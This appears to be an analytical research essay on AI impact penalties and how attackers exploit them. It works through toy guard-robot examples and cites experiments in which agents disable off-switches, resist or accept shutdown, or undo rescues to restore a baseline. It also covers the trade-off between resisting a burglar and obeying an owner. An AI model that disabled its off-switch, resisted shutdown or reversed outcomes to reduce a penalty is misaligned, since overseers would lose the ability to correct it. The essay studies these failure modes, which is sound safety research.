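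These totals assume a single penalty at the end of the shift. The general formula applies the penalty at every step, so under the initial inaction baseline the thief's loss is counted again each time. Holding the goods for n steps gives 10 − 8n, which is −6 after two steps. Taking the goods and returning them at the next step gives 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, so the guard still stops the thief and returns the loot, but sooner. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline partly to avoid penalizing a single action repeatedly.

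The starting-state baseline passed the vase test because the vase was intact when the agent began. It would work less well for a guard that the owner calls in after a theft. The thief already has the goods when the guard starts work, so the baseline is again a world in which he keeps them, and the totals are again 2 and 9.

### Which rescues are at risk

The vase experiments involved no thief, and their penalties counted only the agent's own options. So a robot can have a reason to undo a rescue even if its penalty gives no weight to an attacker's returns. In the earlier example of the saboteur and the machine, suppose the robot earns a one-time reward for sending the saboteur away. Under the initial inaction baseline, the machine would have been broken by now, so an absolute-change penalty applies for as long as the robot could use the machine. The robot can end the penalty by breaking the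 machine itself.

The problem also arises when the stakes are high. In 2018, researchers discussing impact penalties online considered an agent that deflects an asteroid on course for Earth. In the baseline, the asteroid hits and kills everyone. In the actual world, people go on building houses and having children, none of which happens in the baseline. If the agent is penalized for any such difference, it has an incentive to return the world to the baseline by killing everyone itself. A one-off reward for deflecting the asteroid can't prevent this, however large it is, because the agent has already collected it.

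The same reasoning applies to any rescue, because a rescue always changes what would otherwise have happened. A robot that puts out a fire could reduce this kind of penalty by relighting the fire.

A decrease-only penalty on people's returns avoids these disasters. Nobody is worse off because the asteroid missed, so the penalty is 0 and the guard has nothing to offset. The same is true of the fire, unless somebody stood to collect the insurance. But when a theft fails, the thief is worse off. The penalty therefore gives the guard a reason to reverse only those rescues in which somebody wanted the harm to happen.

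The exception in the vase experiment doesn't apply to the thief. There, undiscounted reachability gave a penalty of 0 because the agent could reverse its own action. The guard can also reverse its action, but the thief can't undo what the guard did, and his cumulative reward is lower for as long as the guard keeps the goods.

### The open door

So far the stepwise baseline looks like the better choice for a guard. Krakovna and colleagues favoured it in 2018, and *Attainable Utility Preservation* calls it probably the correct baseline for near-term agents. But in their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial inaction baseline because of a case in which an agent leaves a door open.

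In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent simulates opening the door and then doing nothing. The vase breaks in this simulation, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open. The broken vase is now part of the default, and the agent doesn't reduce its penalty by preventing the break. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, because doing so avoids the penalty.

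Now suppose the threat is a burglar, who is worse than the wind. The guard earns a reward of 10 for an errand outside. If it leaves the door open, the burglar will take goods worth 8 to him and 8 to the owner. Closing the door reduces the guard's reward by 1. The penalty is the same decrease-only one as before, and it counts both the burglar and the owner.

Under the initial inaction baseline, leaving the door open gives the guard 10 − 8 = 2, because the owner loses 8 compared with a world in which the guard stayed in. Closing it gives 10 − 1 = 9. Under the stepwise baseline, the guard loses 8 when it opens the door, so it has 2 if it then walks away. Closing the door would subtract 1, and another 8 because it reduces the burglar's return by that much compared with leaving it open. That leaves −7, so the guard does worse by correcting its own mistake.

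| What the guard does | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loot from the thief | 2 | 2 |
| Hands it back | 9 | −7 |
| Leaves the door open for the burglar | 2 | 2 |
| Closes it | 9 | −7 |

The numbers are the same in both cases because the guard has taken 8 from someone and can give it back for 1. We want the guard to return the 8 if it took it from the owner by opening the door, but not if it took it from the thief by recovering stolen goods. The guard returns the 8 in both cases with the initial inaction baseline and in neither with the stepwise baseline.

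If the penalty counted only the owner and not the burglar, closing the door would score higher, but still only 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 under the stepwise baseline. That is less than 2, so the guard would leave the door open.

Krakovna, posting on a forum as Vika, describes a more alarming version. A car accelerates towards a red light at a crossing and will hit a pedestrian if it does nothing more. The stepwise penalty for the collision applies when the car accelerates. By the time the car reaches the light, the collision is the default, so it incurs no further penalty, while braking probably would.

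In the comments on that post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent's earlier preferences conflict with its later ones. Before leaving, the guard at the door would give up anything less than 8 to fit a spring that closes the door automatically, because it would then avoid the penalty for the burglary. A moment later, with the door open and no spring, it won't give up even 1 to close the door by hand. Someone selling springs could therefore get the guard to give up far more than it would lose by closing the door itself.

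### Paying for goods that stay recovered

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that offsetting can be good or bad, depending on whether the effect is part of the task. The guard shouldn't undo the recovery of the goods, because the owner wanted them back. But it should close the door after an errand and mend a window it broke while catching the thief, because neither effect was part of what the owner wanted done. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all of these reversals, including the useful ones.

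They suggest keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the task reward. In the vase example, the agent would earn a reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for moving it, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back. They argue that this doesn't ask too much of the designer, who has to specify the task anyway.

The guard now gets a reward of 10 at the end of the shift if the owner has the goods, and nothing at the moment of recovery. Keeping the goods from the thief still gives 10 − 8 = 2. Stopping the thief and then handing the goods back to him now gives −1, and standing by gives 0. So the guard stops the thief and the owner keeps the goods. The guard also closes the door after its errand, because the baseline hasn't changed. Of the arrangements considered here, only this one gives the right result in both cases with a reward of 10.

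The owner could get much the same result by paying only when the goods are in a safe that the guard can't open. The reward can then be a single payment, because the guard can't undo the recovery after being paid.

Neither arrangement helps if the reward for the task is too small. With a reward of 5, keeping the goods from the thief gives −3, so the guard stands by, as it did under the stepwise baseline. The reward has to be greater than βG, so the owner must still set it according to what the goods are worth to the thief. If the penalty applies at every step, the guard must also receive a reward greater than 8 at every step. If the rewards stop at midnight and the penalty doesn't, the guard has a reason to return the goods just after midnight.

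For cases where the designer can't change the reward in this way, Vika proposes restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the guard had been rewarded for recovering the goods, its actions would be compared with doing nothing from that point on, so returning the goods would no longer reduce the penalty. This assumes that the agent is rewarded only for real progress on the task, with no small intermediate rewards to guide its learning.

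It would also bring back the open-door problem in some cases. Suppose the guard leaves the door open as it runs out after a thief, and a second thief is waiting outside. When the guard catches the first thief, it receives its reward and the baseline restarts with the door open. The penalty it receives then would include the coming burglary, but closing the door afterward would not reduce its penalty. The guard would have a reason to close the door only before it caught the first thief, when stopping to close it might let the thief get away.

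## An attacker who switches the robot off

A burglar who knows that a robot is guarding the place may try to switch it off first. This is a good plan if the robot has an absolute-change penalty, because Turner and colleagues chose that kind of penalty partly so that an agent would let people switch it off.

### A level with an off-switch

The researchers tested this in a small level called *Correction*. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, and the researchers wanted it to leave the switch alone and fail the task. An agent that disabled the switch and reached the goal got a performance score of −1 (1 for the goal minus 2 for disabling the switch), while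 one that let the episode end got 0.

| Agent | Baseline | Penalises gains? | Disables the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | Yes |
| AUP | Stepwise inaction, nine steps ahead | Yes | No |
| AUP, initial inaction | Initial inaction | Yes | No |
| AUP, starting state | Starting state | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, decrease-only | Stepwise inaction, nine steps ahead | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | No | Yes |
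| AUP, learned by trial and error | Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Yes | Yes |

Disabling the switch lets the agent attain more than it could under the inaction baseline, as hiding did for the robot that people were about to switch off. Only an absolute-change penalty counts that increase. Under a decrease-only penalty, the agent still gets the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and has no reason not to disable the switch. The starting-state baseline uses a state in which the agent was already running, so staying on counts as little change and shutting down counts as a loss.

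*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary on the DeepMind Safety Research blog, describes a separate set of experiments with the same level. Agents with decrease-only versions of the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties disabled the switch, while agents with absolute-change versions left it alone. The two sets of experiments gave different results for the starting-state baseline but the same result for the effect of penalising gains.

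The learned agent disabled the switch even though its penalty counted gains. The penalty compared acting with waiting for a single step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996. Increasing λ, the weight on the penalty, didn't solve the problem. The agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that weight it no longer gained anything by reaching the goal.

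The longer comparison described earlier makes the robot accept shutdown, but it also helps a burglar who wants to switch the robot off. With the one-step comparison, he would have to surprise the robot, because if it saw him coming a step early, it could disable its switch at almost no penalty. The robot incurs the full penalty for protecting itself under the longer comparison, even when he is several steps away.

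### A signal or an obstacle

In 2018, Turner presented the method in a forum post under the name TurnTrout. Krakovna, again posting as Vika, raised one of the first objections in the comments. She observed that the switch in this kind of level could be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle, which it should disable. A penalty on gains leads to the same behaviour in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. To get both right, the agent would need to know where the obstacle came from, and the level doesn't contain that information.

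*Attainable Utility Preservation* says the level has about 19 states, too few to represent designers who want to shut the agent down and reprogram it. The essay counts this in the method's favour, because the agent defers to people the level doesn't include. But the same 19 states could represent a burglar about to switch off a guard. The agents would behave exactly as before, but the researchers would now fail AUP and pass its decrease-only variant.

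Turner replied that the designers could allow the agent more impact if it wasn't overcoming obstacles. Beyond that, he didn't think they should create problems for themselves by requiring the agent to tell the two cases apart. He considered it extremely important to remove the agent's incentive to survive.

An example from his post shows what a larger allowance would do. A robot can stand in any of three squares, and each of its three auxiliary goals is worth 1 when the robot is in a particular square. Its main goal is to be in the left square, where it already is. A human is 95% likely to switch it off. If the robot disables the switch, it can attain each auxiliary goal in the 95% of cases where it would have been off, so the average change in attainable value is 0.95. Dividing this by 0.5, the impact of a small reference action, gives a penalty of 1.9. The main goal is worth at most 1,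 so the robot doesn't disable the switch.

In another version, the robot at first thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the human will switch it off, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.002. When the robot sees the human getting ready to switch it off, the penalty rises to about 1.9. An intruder reaching for a guard robot's switch would raise the penalty in the same way.

More generally, let p be the chance that someone switches the robot off and N the amount of impact that the designers allow, which was 1 above. Disabling the switch raises the expected value of the main goal by p, so the robot does it when

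$$p>\frac{p}{0.5\,N}$$

The chance p cancels out, so the robot protects itself only when N > 2, however likely an attack is. Above that threshold, it overcomes obstacles, as Turner suggested, but it also disables the switch when its supervisor reaches for it. No value of N makes the robot both resist the burglar and accept shutdown by its supervisor.

### The agent and the box

Another commenter on TurnTrout's post asked about an agent that humans will soon put in a box, where it can do much less, but that could almost certainly seize control from them. The commenter expected the penalty to be greater for going into the box than for seizing control, because seizing control would preserve the agent's abilities.

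Turner answered that the penalty would be greater for seizing control. Impact is measured against a baseline in which the agent does nothing, so if the agent would go into the box by default, preventing that carries a heavy penalty. An agent that doesn't resist loses a great deal compared with the day before, but nothing compared with the baseline.

This answer is reassuring if the robot's designers are the ones putting it in a box, but less so if burglars are locking it in a cupboard. An attacker doesn't need to find the off-switch, because anything about to reduce what the robot can do has the same effect on the penalty. Suppose the robot can attain 10 if it is free and 1 if it is locked in the cupboard. Once a burglar is pushing it through the door, the baseline is 1, so getting away gives an absolute-change penalty of 9, while letting him shut the door gives a penalty of 0.

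The baseline does make it harder for a burglar to talk the robot into shutting itself down than to press the off button. If nobody is going to switch the robot off, shutting itself down would be a loss compared with the baseline of doing nothing, and both absolute-change and decrease-only penalties include that loss.

### The price of each rule

In the earlier necklace example, the penalty for stopping the thief was 0. Suppose the thief first tries to switch the robot off. The robot can attain 10 if it stays on and 0 if it is off. With a weight of 1, an absolute-change penalty now penalizes the robot by 10 for stopping him, so attacking the robot first makes the necklace much easier to steal.

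The owner could try to outweigh the penalty by rewarding the robot for completing its shift. If the reward is 6, staying on gives 6 − 10 = −4 and letting the thief switch it off gives 0, so the robot lets him. If the reward is 12, staying on gives 2 and the robot resists. But suppose the robot mistakes the owner's daughter for a burglar and won't let her in, so the owner comes to switch it off. Staying on still gives 2, so the reward that makes the robot resist a thief also makes it resist its owner.

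A decrease-only penalty doesn't penalize the robot for staying on, whoever is at the switch. If resisting has no other downside, even a reward of 0.1 for completing the shift is enough to make the robot resist. When the robot is the target, the rule can't remove the penalty for resisting the thief without also removing it for resisting the owner. This makes the rule a less obvious fix than it seemed when a saboteur was attacking a machine.

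Designers have a strong case for keeping the penalty on gains. Turner and colleagues assume that people will often specify the reward wrongly at first and correct it later. If a factory robot paints vases the wrong colour, someone needs to be able to stop it and change its instructions. In a later comment on the 2018 post, TurnTrout calls power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed behaviour. He argues that, unless its goal is evil in itself, an agent seems to have a reason to hurt people only when doing so makes it more able to achieve that goal. For almost any goal, staying switched on is one of the most useful ways to gain that ability.

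An exception for intruders would also be risky if the agent decided who counts as one. An agent with a badly specified task would do better on it by classifying its supervisor as an intruder, because it could then resist the supervisor without penalty. If the penalty applies to all resistance, the agent gains nothing from this misclassification.

Anyone can use this obedience against the people the robot guards. A burglar can do so without hacking the robot or learning a password, by making shutdown the default outcome. How much this matters depends on what the robot can do. An owner can report a burglary and buy better locks, but people might never regain control of a highly capable agent that resisted them. It is probably better for such an agent to accept too many shutdowns than too few. The opposite may well be true for a small robot with a torch and an alarm, since its owner could always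 wait for the battery to run down.

Krakovna thought an impact penalty shouldn't have to settle this. In the 2018 discussion, she worried that penalising gains would cripple the agent, and suspected that a more specialised technique might handle shutdown better.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose a specialised technique that trains agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent may prefer collecting three coins in an hour to collecting two, but it has no preference between operating for an hour and operating for a day. It therefore lacks the usual reason to resist shutdown. They tested the idea on simple agents in grid worlds with coins and a button that delays the end of the episode.

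A designer could combine a decrease-only penalty with a robot that has no preference about how long it stays on. The robot could then save the machine without resisting its owner, but it would also seem to have no reason to stop a burglar from switching it off. Handling shutdown separately from the impact penalty would give the designer more freedom in choosing the penalty, but the burglar could still switch the robot off.

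### Who is at the switch

*The shutdown problem*, an essay on keeping agents willing to shut down, assumes a shutdown button that is "always operational and within our control". If a burglar reaches the button, it is no longer within our control. The robot would need to know who is about to switch it off and whether that person has the authority to do so.

Even that may not be enough. Another reader of TurnTrout's post, discussing Vika's objection, argued that an agent should accept changes to its goals only from certain people and only in certain situations. For example, if the owner breaks a vase on purpose to make a kaleidoscope, the agent should treat the broken vase as the new desired state. Similarly, the owner may lean on the switch by accident, or a burglar may force him to press it, so the robot would also need to know whether he means to switch it off and is free to choose.

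None of this follows from attainable utilities, which measure how much the robot could do with the switch on or off. That is the same whether the owner or the burglar uses the switch. Daniel Filan asked Krakovna on AXRP whether a measure of side effects could be independent of what humans want. Ordinary changes in the weather probably shouldn't count as an agent's side effects, he said, but deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city should, and he wondered what separates the two apart from what people care about. Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of values and useful in the way its designers want. Who should be able to switch off a robot also depends on values, so somebody has to specify that separately from the penalty. The robot also needs a way to identify those people that is hard to fake, since a burglar who can pass for the owner could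 switch off even a robot that obeys only its owner.

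## Lowering or removing the attacker's weight

If somebody has to tell the robot who the owner is, the designer can use the same information in the impact penalty and give a thief's returns less weight than the owner's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow for this in a version of the expected sum that has a separate caring coefficient for each agent. At the end of its job, the robot receives

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

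This is the same expected sum as before, except that each agent i has its own possible value functions, $V^{(i)}_j$, and its own weight, $\alpha_i$. The basic version draws all the value functions from one pool, and a single function may combine several people's returns. A designer who uses it therefore can't pick out the thief.

### Thresholds in the workshop

In the workshop, locking the door gives the owner 10 and the thief 0, and the robot loses 1. Leaving the door open gives the owner 2 and the thief 8. The owner's weight stays at 1, and w is the thief's weight.

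Under the expected sum, locking the door scores 10 − 1 = 9 for any w, since a locked-out thief gets nothing. Leaving it open scores 2 + 8w, so the robot locks the door once w is below 7/8. With equal weights, locking scores only 1 point less than leaving it open, so a small reduction in w is enough.

The threshold isn't always so generous. With L for the owner's loss, G for the thief's gain and c for the cost of acting, the robot locks the door when

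$$w<\frac{L-c}{G}$$

If the thief would gain 20 from tools that are worth 8 to the owner, w has to be below 7/20. If someone rewrites the first thief's rewards on a scale ten times as large, w has to be below 7/80. A weight of 0 avoids the problem of units, because the robot then locks the door whenever L exceeds c. It also makes the robot as cautious as the owner. When the first thief turns up with probability q, a robot with w = 0.5 locks the door only if q is above 25%, while a robot with w = 0 locks it if q is above 12.5%, as the owner would.

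The negative-change rule is harder to repair because it caps the owner's contribution at 2 whether or not the robot locks the door. Locking scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and leaving the door open scores 2 + 8w. At w = 0 the robot still leaves it open, by 2 to 1. The thief's loss no longer lowers the robot's score, but protecting the owner doesn't raise it, and turning the key still subtracts 1. The robot locks the door only when w is below −1/8, which means it has to count the thief's loss as good.

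Setting the thief's weight to 0 does help if the owner also rewards the robot for locking up. Any reward above 1 is then enough, whereas with equal weights it had to be more than 9.

The worst-case rule also has a version with separate coefficients, in which the robot maximises the lowest weighted return. Giving the thief a weight of 0 fails here for a different reason. His weighted return is always 0, which is lower than the owner's 10 or 2, so he counts as the worst-off person whether or not he gets the tools. Locking the door scores 0 − 1 = −1 and leaving it open scores 0, so the robot leaves it open. If the designer removes the thief from the calculation, the lowest return is the owner's, and the robot locks the door because locking scores 9 and leaving it open scores 2.

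That last result assumes that the robot is also left out of the calculation, but the published formula takes the minimum over all agents, including the robot. If the robot expects no further reward after its shift, its own return of 0 becomes the lowest, and removing the thief from the calculation makes no difference.

Lowering a thief's weight can help him under this rule, because it makes him look poorer and the rule favours whoever looks poorest. The thief with a steady job has 5 if the door is locked and 13 if it's open. With equal weights, locking the door scores 4 and leaving it open scores 2, so the robot locks him out. With w = 0.5, locking scores 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and leaving the door open still scores 2, so the robot lets him in.

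The problem depends on where the zero point of the returns is set. Suppose we subtract 20 from everyone's return, which changes nobody's preferences. The owner now has −10 with the door locked and −18 with it open. A thief with a weight of 0 has a weighted return of 0, so the thief is never the worst off. Locking scores −11 and leaving the door open scores −18, so a weight of 0 works as well as removal. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' grid worlds, agents mostly lose a point per step and returns are negative, so a designer could test this rule there and never see it fail.

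When the options count includes one task each for the owner and the thief, locking the door scores 1 − 1 = 0 and leaving it open scores 1 + w. Locking therefore scores higher only if the thief's weight, w, is below −1.

| Rule | Equal weights: lock / open | Thief's weight 0: lock / open | Thief removed: lock / open | Robot locks the door when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 9 / 10 | 9 / 2 | 9 / 2 | w < 7/8 |
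| Negative change only | 1 / 10 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | w < −1/8 |
| Lowest weighted return | −1 / 2 | −1 / 0 | 9 / 2 | w < −1/8, or thief removed |
| Options count | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | w < −1 |

So under the sum, ignoring the thief is enough to get the robot to lock the door, but it isn't enough under the negative-change rule or the options count if locking the door has some downside for the robot.

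### A fence around a garden

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested separate coefficients in a small grid world where a robot and two other agents all want to get from the same starting point to an exit. Each loses 1 per step. One agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if someone walks through it. In their 2024 retelling of the experiment, they called the garden's owner Alice and the third agent Bob. The robot gives itself and Bob a weight of 1 throughout.

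When Alice's weight is 0, the robot walks through her garden. When her weight is 1, it goes around. When her weight is 10, it builds a fence, which costs it 50, and Bob also has to take the longer path.

The fence is worth building only if it keeps out someone other than the robot, since the robot could protect the garden from itself by going around. If Bob would otherwise walk through, the fence saves Alice 20, which is worth 20α to a robot that gives her a weight of α. Against that, the robot has to set the 50 and Bob's extra steps, x. It builds the fence when

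$$\alpha>\frac{50+x}{20}$$

or a little above 2.5. This is the closest that these experiments come to a robot stopping somebody from doing damage, and the robot does it without giving the trespasser any less weight than before.

Raising the victim's weight also works in the workshop under the expected sum. If the thief's weight stays at 1 and the owner's is α, locking the door scores 10α − 1 and leaving it open scores 2α + 8, so the robot locks it when α is above 9/8. Raising the owner's weight doesn't work under the negative-change rule, because that rule adds 2α to both scores, or under the lowest weighted return, because the locked-out thief has 0 whatever the owner's weight.

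But a robot that gives one person a high weight will do too much for her. In the garden example, the robot spends 50 to save Alice 20, so the three of them together are at least 30 worse off. A fence also stops people who would have done no harm. Even if Bob would have walked carefully between the flower beds, he would still have had to go the long way round.

### A fence against a deer

In an appendix to the 2021 preprint, the researchers suggest another way to use weights: the robot could give a negative weight to options that end in states it doesn't like. For example, a deer might have the option to eat the plants in a vegetable garden, and the robot might build a fence to prevent this. The researchers didn't test this idea.

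This suggestion applies the negative weight to one of the deer's options rather than to the deer itself. The robot can give full weight to the deer's option to drink from the stream and still fence off the vegetables. Similarly, a designer could give the thief's option to carry off the tools a weight of −2 and leave the weights of his other options unchanged. Locking the workshop door then scores 0 and leaving it open scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot locks it.

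A negative weight on an option also limits how much the robot can gain by removing it. Once the deer can't reach the vegetables, the robot gains nothing more by making them harder to reach. Shooting the deer would remove the same option as the fence, but it would also remove all the deer's other options, which still have positive weight. The designer does have to list the bad options in advance, which is much like having to list every vase.

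### What else a negative weight rewards

A negative weight on a person's returns has no such limit. Under the negative-change rule, w = −0.2 is low enough to make the robot lock the door. Suppose the thief has parked his van outside, and the robot can smash the windscreen. Doing so lowers the robot's return by 1 and the thief's by 10, and it doesn't stop him from taking the tools.

| What the robot does | Thief's return | Robot's score |
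|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.4 |
| Locks the door | 0 | 1.0 |
| Smashes the windscreen | −2 | 1.4 |
| Does both | −10 | 2.0 |

The robot locks the door and smashes the windscreen if it can. If it has time for only one, it smashes the windscreen and leaves the door open, so the owner loses his tools. The robot is trying to make the thief worse off, and preventing the theft is just one way to do that.

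Choosing the weight more carefully can't prevent this. The robot will lock the door only if the weight makes it worth losing 1 to take 8 from the thief. At that weight, it is also worth losing 1 on any other action that takes at least 8 from him, even long after he has given up and gone home. The cap in the negative-change rule doesn't help, since it limits only what the thief can gain.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn about this sort of use when discussing their work's social impact. They say a designer could set a caring coefficient to make the robot deliberately reduce other people's wellbeing or agency. They add that techniques for systematically making fair decisions can also be used to make unfair ones just as systematically.

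Under the expected sum, nobody needs a negative weight, and there is a good case for keeping the thief's weight above 0. A robot that gives the thief no weight would ride over his bicycle to save one step. With w = 0.5, the robot still locks the door, by a score of 9 to 6, but it would go around a bicycle worth 10 to him, because wrecking it would lower the robot's score by 5. That seems close to how we want a guard to behave, using only enough force to stop the theft. In the workshop, the other rules have the robot leave the door open at any positive weight.

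### Rules that favour the person with least power

Some researchers have the robot weigh everybody's power by the same formula, so that the people with the least power count most, rather than single anyone out. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system whose only objective is to increase and balance human power in this way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the idea further by deriving the formulas from a list of axioms.

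They measure a person's power by how many different goals that person could attain, without asking which goals the person has. In the 2026 version, $C_h^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that person h would attain goal g from state s, given how everyone is likely to behave. The person's power in bits is

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where ζ is above 1, and they suggest 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at even odds, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, so the measure rewards reliability. They then combine everyone's power:

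$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter ξ sets how much weight the weakest people get. With ξ = 1, the value chosen in the 2025 paper, each person contributes one divided by the effective number of goals they can attain, and the robot tries to keep the total of these fractions low. Raising one person from one goal to two lowers the total by 0.5, while raising someone from 100 goals to 101 lowers it by only about 0.0001.

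This works well against a thief who can attain many other goals. Suppose he can attain 100 goals without the tools and 101 with them, while the owner can attain 10 if he keeps the tools and 2 if he loses them. With the door open, the total is 1/2 + 1/101, or about 0.51. With it locked, the total is 1/10 + 1/100 = 0.11, so the robot would tend to lock it. This roughly matches the common-sense view that being locked out of one workshop is a trivial loss of power for most people.

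It works badly against someone with almost no other choices. Suppose the thief can only steal the tools or go home, and the owner can attain 2 goals without the tools and a million with them. Leaving the door open gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Locking it gives 1 + 1/1,000,000, which is slightly worse, so the robot would rather leave it open. The researchers intended this result, but they didn't intend it for thieves. They prove that with ξ = 1, no increase in one person's power, starting from 1 bit, can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two things. With ξ = 2, even increases for three such people can't make up for that loss.

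A robot would face that situation if it had to hold an attacker until the police came. Suppose everyone has two choices when free and one when held. Each free person adds 0.5 to the total and each held person adds 1, and a lower total is better. If the attacker would otherwise hold one victim, the total is 1.5 whether or not the robot restrains him. The robot only softly maximises its objective, meaning that it picks better actions more often but not always, so it would restrain him half the time in a tie. If he would otherwise hold two victims, the total is 2 if the robot restrains him and 2.5 if it doesn't, so restraining him is better.

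The obvious fix, giving the attacker a lower weight, would violate the anonymity axiom, under which the combined power depends only on how much power people have and not on who has it. Another axiom requires the same neutrality about goals, so the goal of stealing the tools counts as much as the goal of painting a picture. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a later version could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but stealing would still get substantial weight because a burglar is quite likely to have that goal.

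They also hypothesise, without a formal analysis, that the robot would be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves, and even more reluctant to give them the means to harm others. Their reason is that the formula penalises inequality. This reasoning holds when the victim would end up weaker than the attacker. If a crowbar takes a burglar from 4 goals to 5 and his victim from 4 to 2, the total rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the robot would withhold the crowbar. If it takes a destitute burglar from 1 goal to 2 and a rich victim from 100 to 50, the total falls from 1.01 to 0.52, and the robot would hand it over.

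The only experiment in the 2025 paper had one robot and one human in a small grid. The human was behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know what he wanted. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. Because only one person was present, the experiment couldn't show how the robot balances one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham say in 2026 that they haven't yet investigated people's ability to influence each other's power, as an attacker influences a victim's.

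They have a good argument for their strong protection of the weakest. They connect it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which even the worst people keep. It also gives a robot that has mistaken someone for an attacker little reason to lock him up.

### Adding a victim

*The Helpful Agent Problem*, which studies favours between language-model agents, tests a different repair. Two agents work on separate tasks in one code repository. One needs a change to a file the other owns, and the reviewer who should approve such changes has stopped answering. The owner can make the change anyway, as a favour. In the tasks designed as traps, the obvious change breaks an absent team's software, but a harmless alternative always exists. For instance, a shared function pads codes to eight characters and the requester needs ten. Changing the eight to a ten would affect every team that uses the function,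 but the owner can avoid this by adding an optional width parameter.

Normally, each agent earned 10 points for every test that its own work passed. Under the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed. The researchers ran this comparison on one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs of ten trap tasks in each condition. They also tried two kinds of feedback without a penalty. Raw feedback listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and causal feedback identified the exact piece of code. The last column is the product of the other two.

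| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of those favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, a drop of 17 per 100 tasks. Only about 3 of those 17 disappeared because the agents did fewer favours. The rest disappeared because the favours they still did were safer. Some of the favours the agents stopped doing were harmless. In one matched pair of tasks, the agent that owned a file safely extended how long another team's logs were kept when there was no penalty. With the penalty, it endorsed the same change but left it for the absent reviewer to make.

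The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because agents in that condition also received a running record of how many points they had lost and how many of the absent team's tests had failed. Feedback alone reduced the share of harmful favours by about as much, and the number of favours went up. Points also can't fully explain the agents' behaviour. The file's owner earned nothing for a favour in any condition, so an agent that only wanted points would have had no reason to do one.

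This experiment has no attacker. The agent asking for the change has an ordinary task, and the penalty doesn't reduce the weight of its interests but adds the absent team's losses, which previously had no weight. The experiment therefore tests adding a victim to the penalty rather than removing an attacker from it.

The two repairs do different work in the workshop. As noted earlier, the expected sum leaves out the owner's loss if the designer treats him as the next person to walk in. The robot's scores for locking the door and leaving it open, with and without that mistake, are as follows:

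| | Thief's weight 1: lock / open | Thief's weight 0: lock / open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss left out | 9 / 18 | 9 / 10 |
| Owner's loss counted | 9 / 10 | 9 / 2 |

Either repair alone leaves the robot 1 point short of locking the door. If a designer removes the thief from the formula and the robot still won't act, the designer should check whether the formula represents the victim at all.

### Taking a friend for a thief

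Every repair that changes the attacker's weight, except the anonymous power rule, needs someone to judge who is attacking. Suppose the person at the workshop door might be a friend with permission to borrow the tools. The friend would gain 8 from them and the owner would lose nothing. If the robot mistakes the friend for a thief, the friend loses that gain and the robot wastes 1. If it mistakes a thief for the friend, the owner loses 8.

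Suppose the visitor is a thief with probability p, and the robot gives a thief a weight of 0 and a friend a weight of 1. Under the expected sum, locking the door scores 9 and leaving it open scores 2p + 18(1 − p), so the robot locks it when p is above 9/16, or about 56%. If the tools were worth only 2 to the friend, the robot would lock the door when p is above 30%.

The lower the weight a rule gives attackers, the more an innocent person loses when the robot mistakes him for one. If the robot wrongly gives a friend a weight of 0.5, he can't borrow the tools, but the robot still goes around his bicycle. At a weight of 0 it may run over the bicycle, and at −0.2 it smashes his windscreen.

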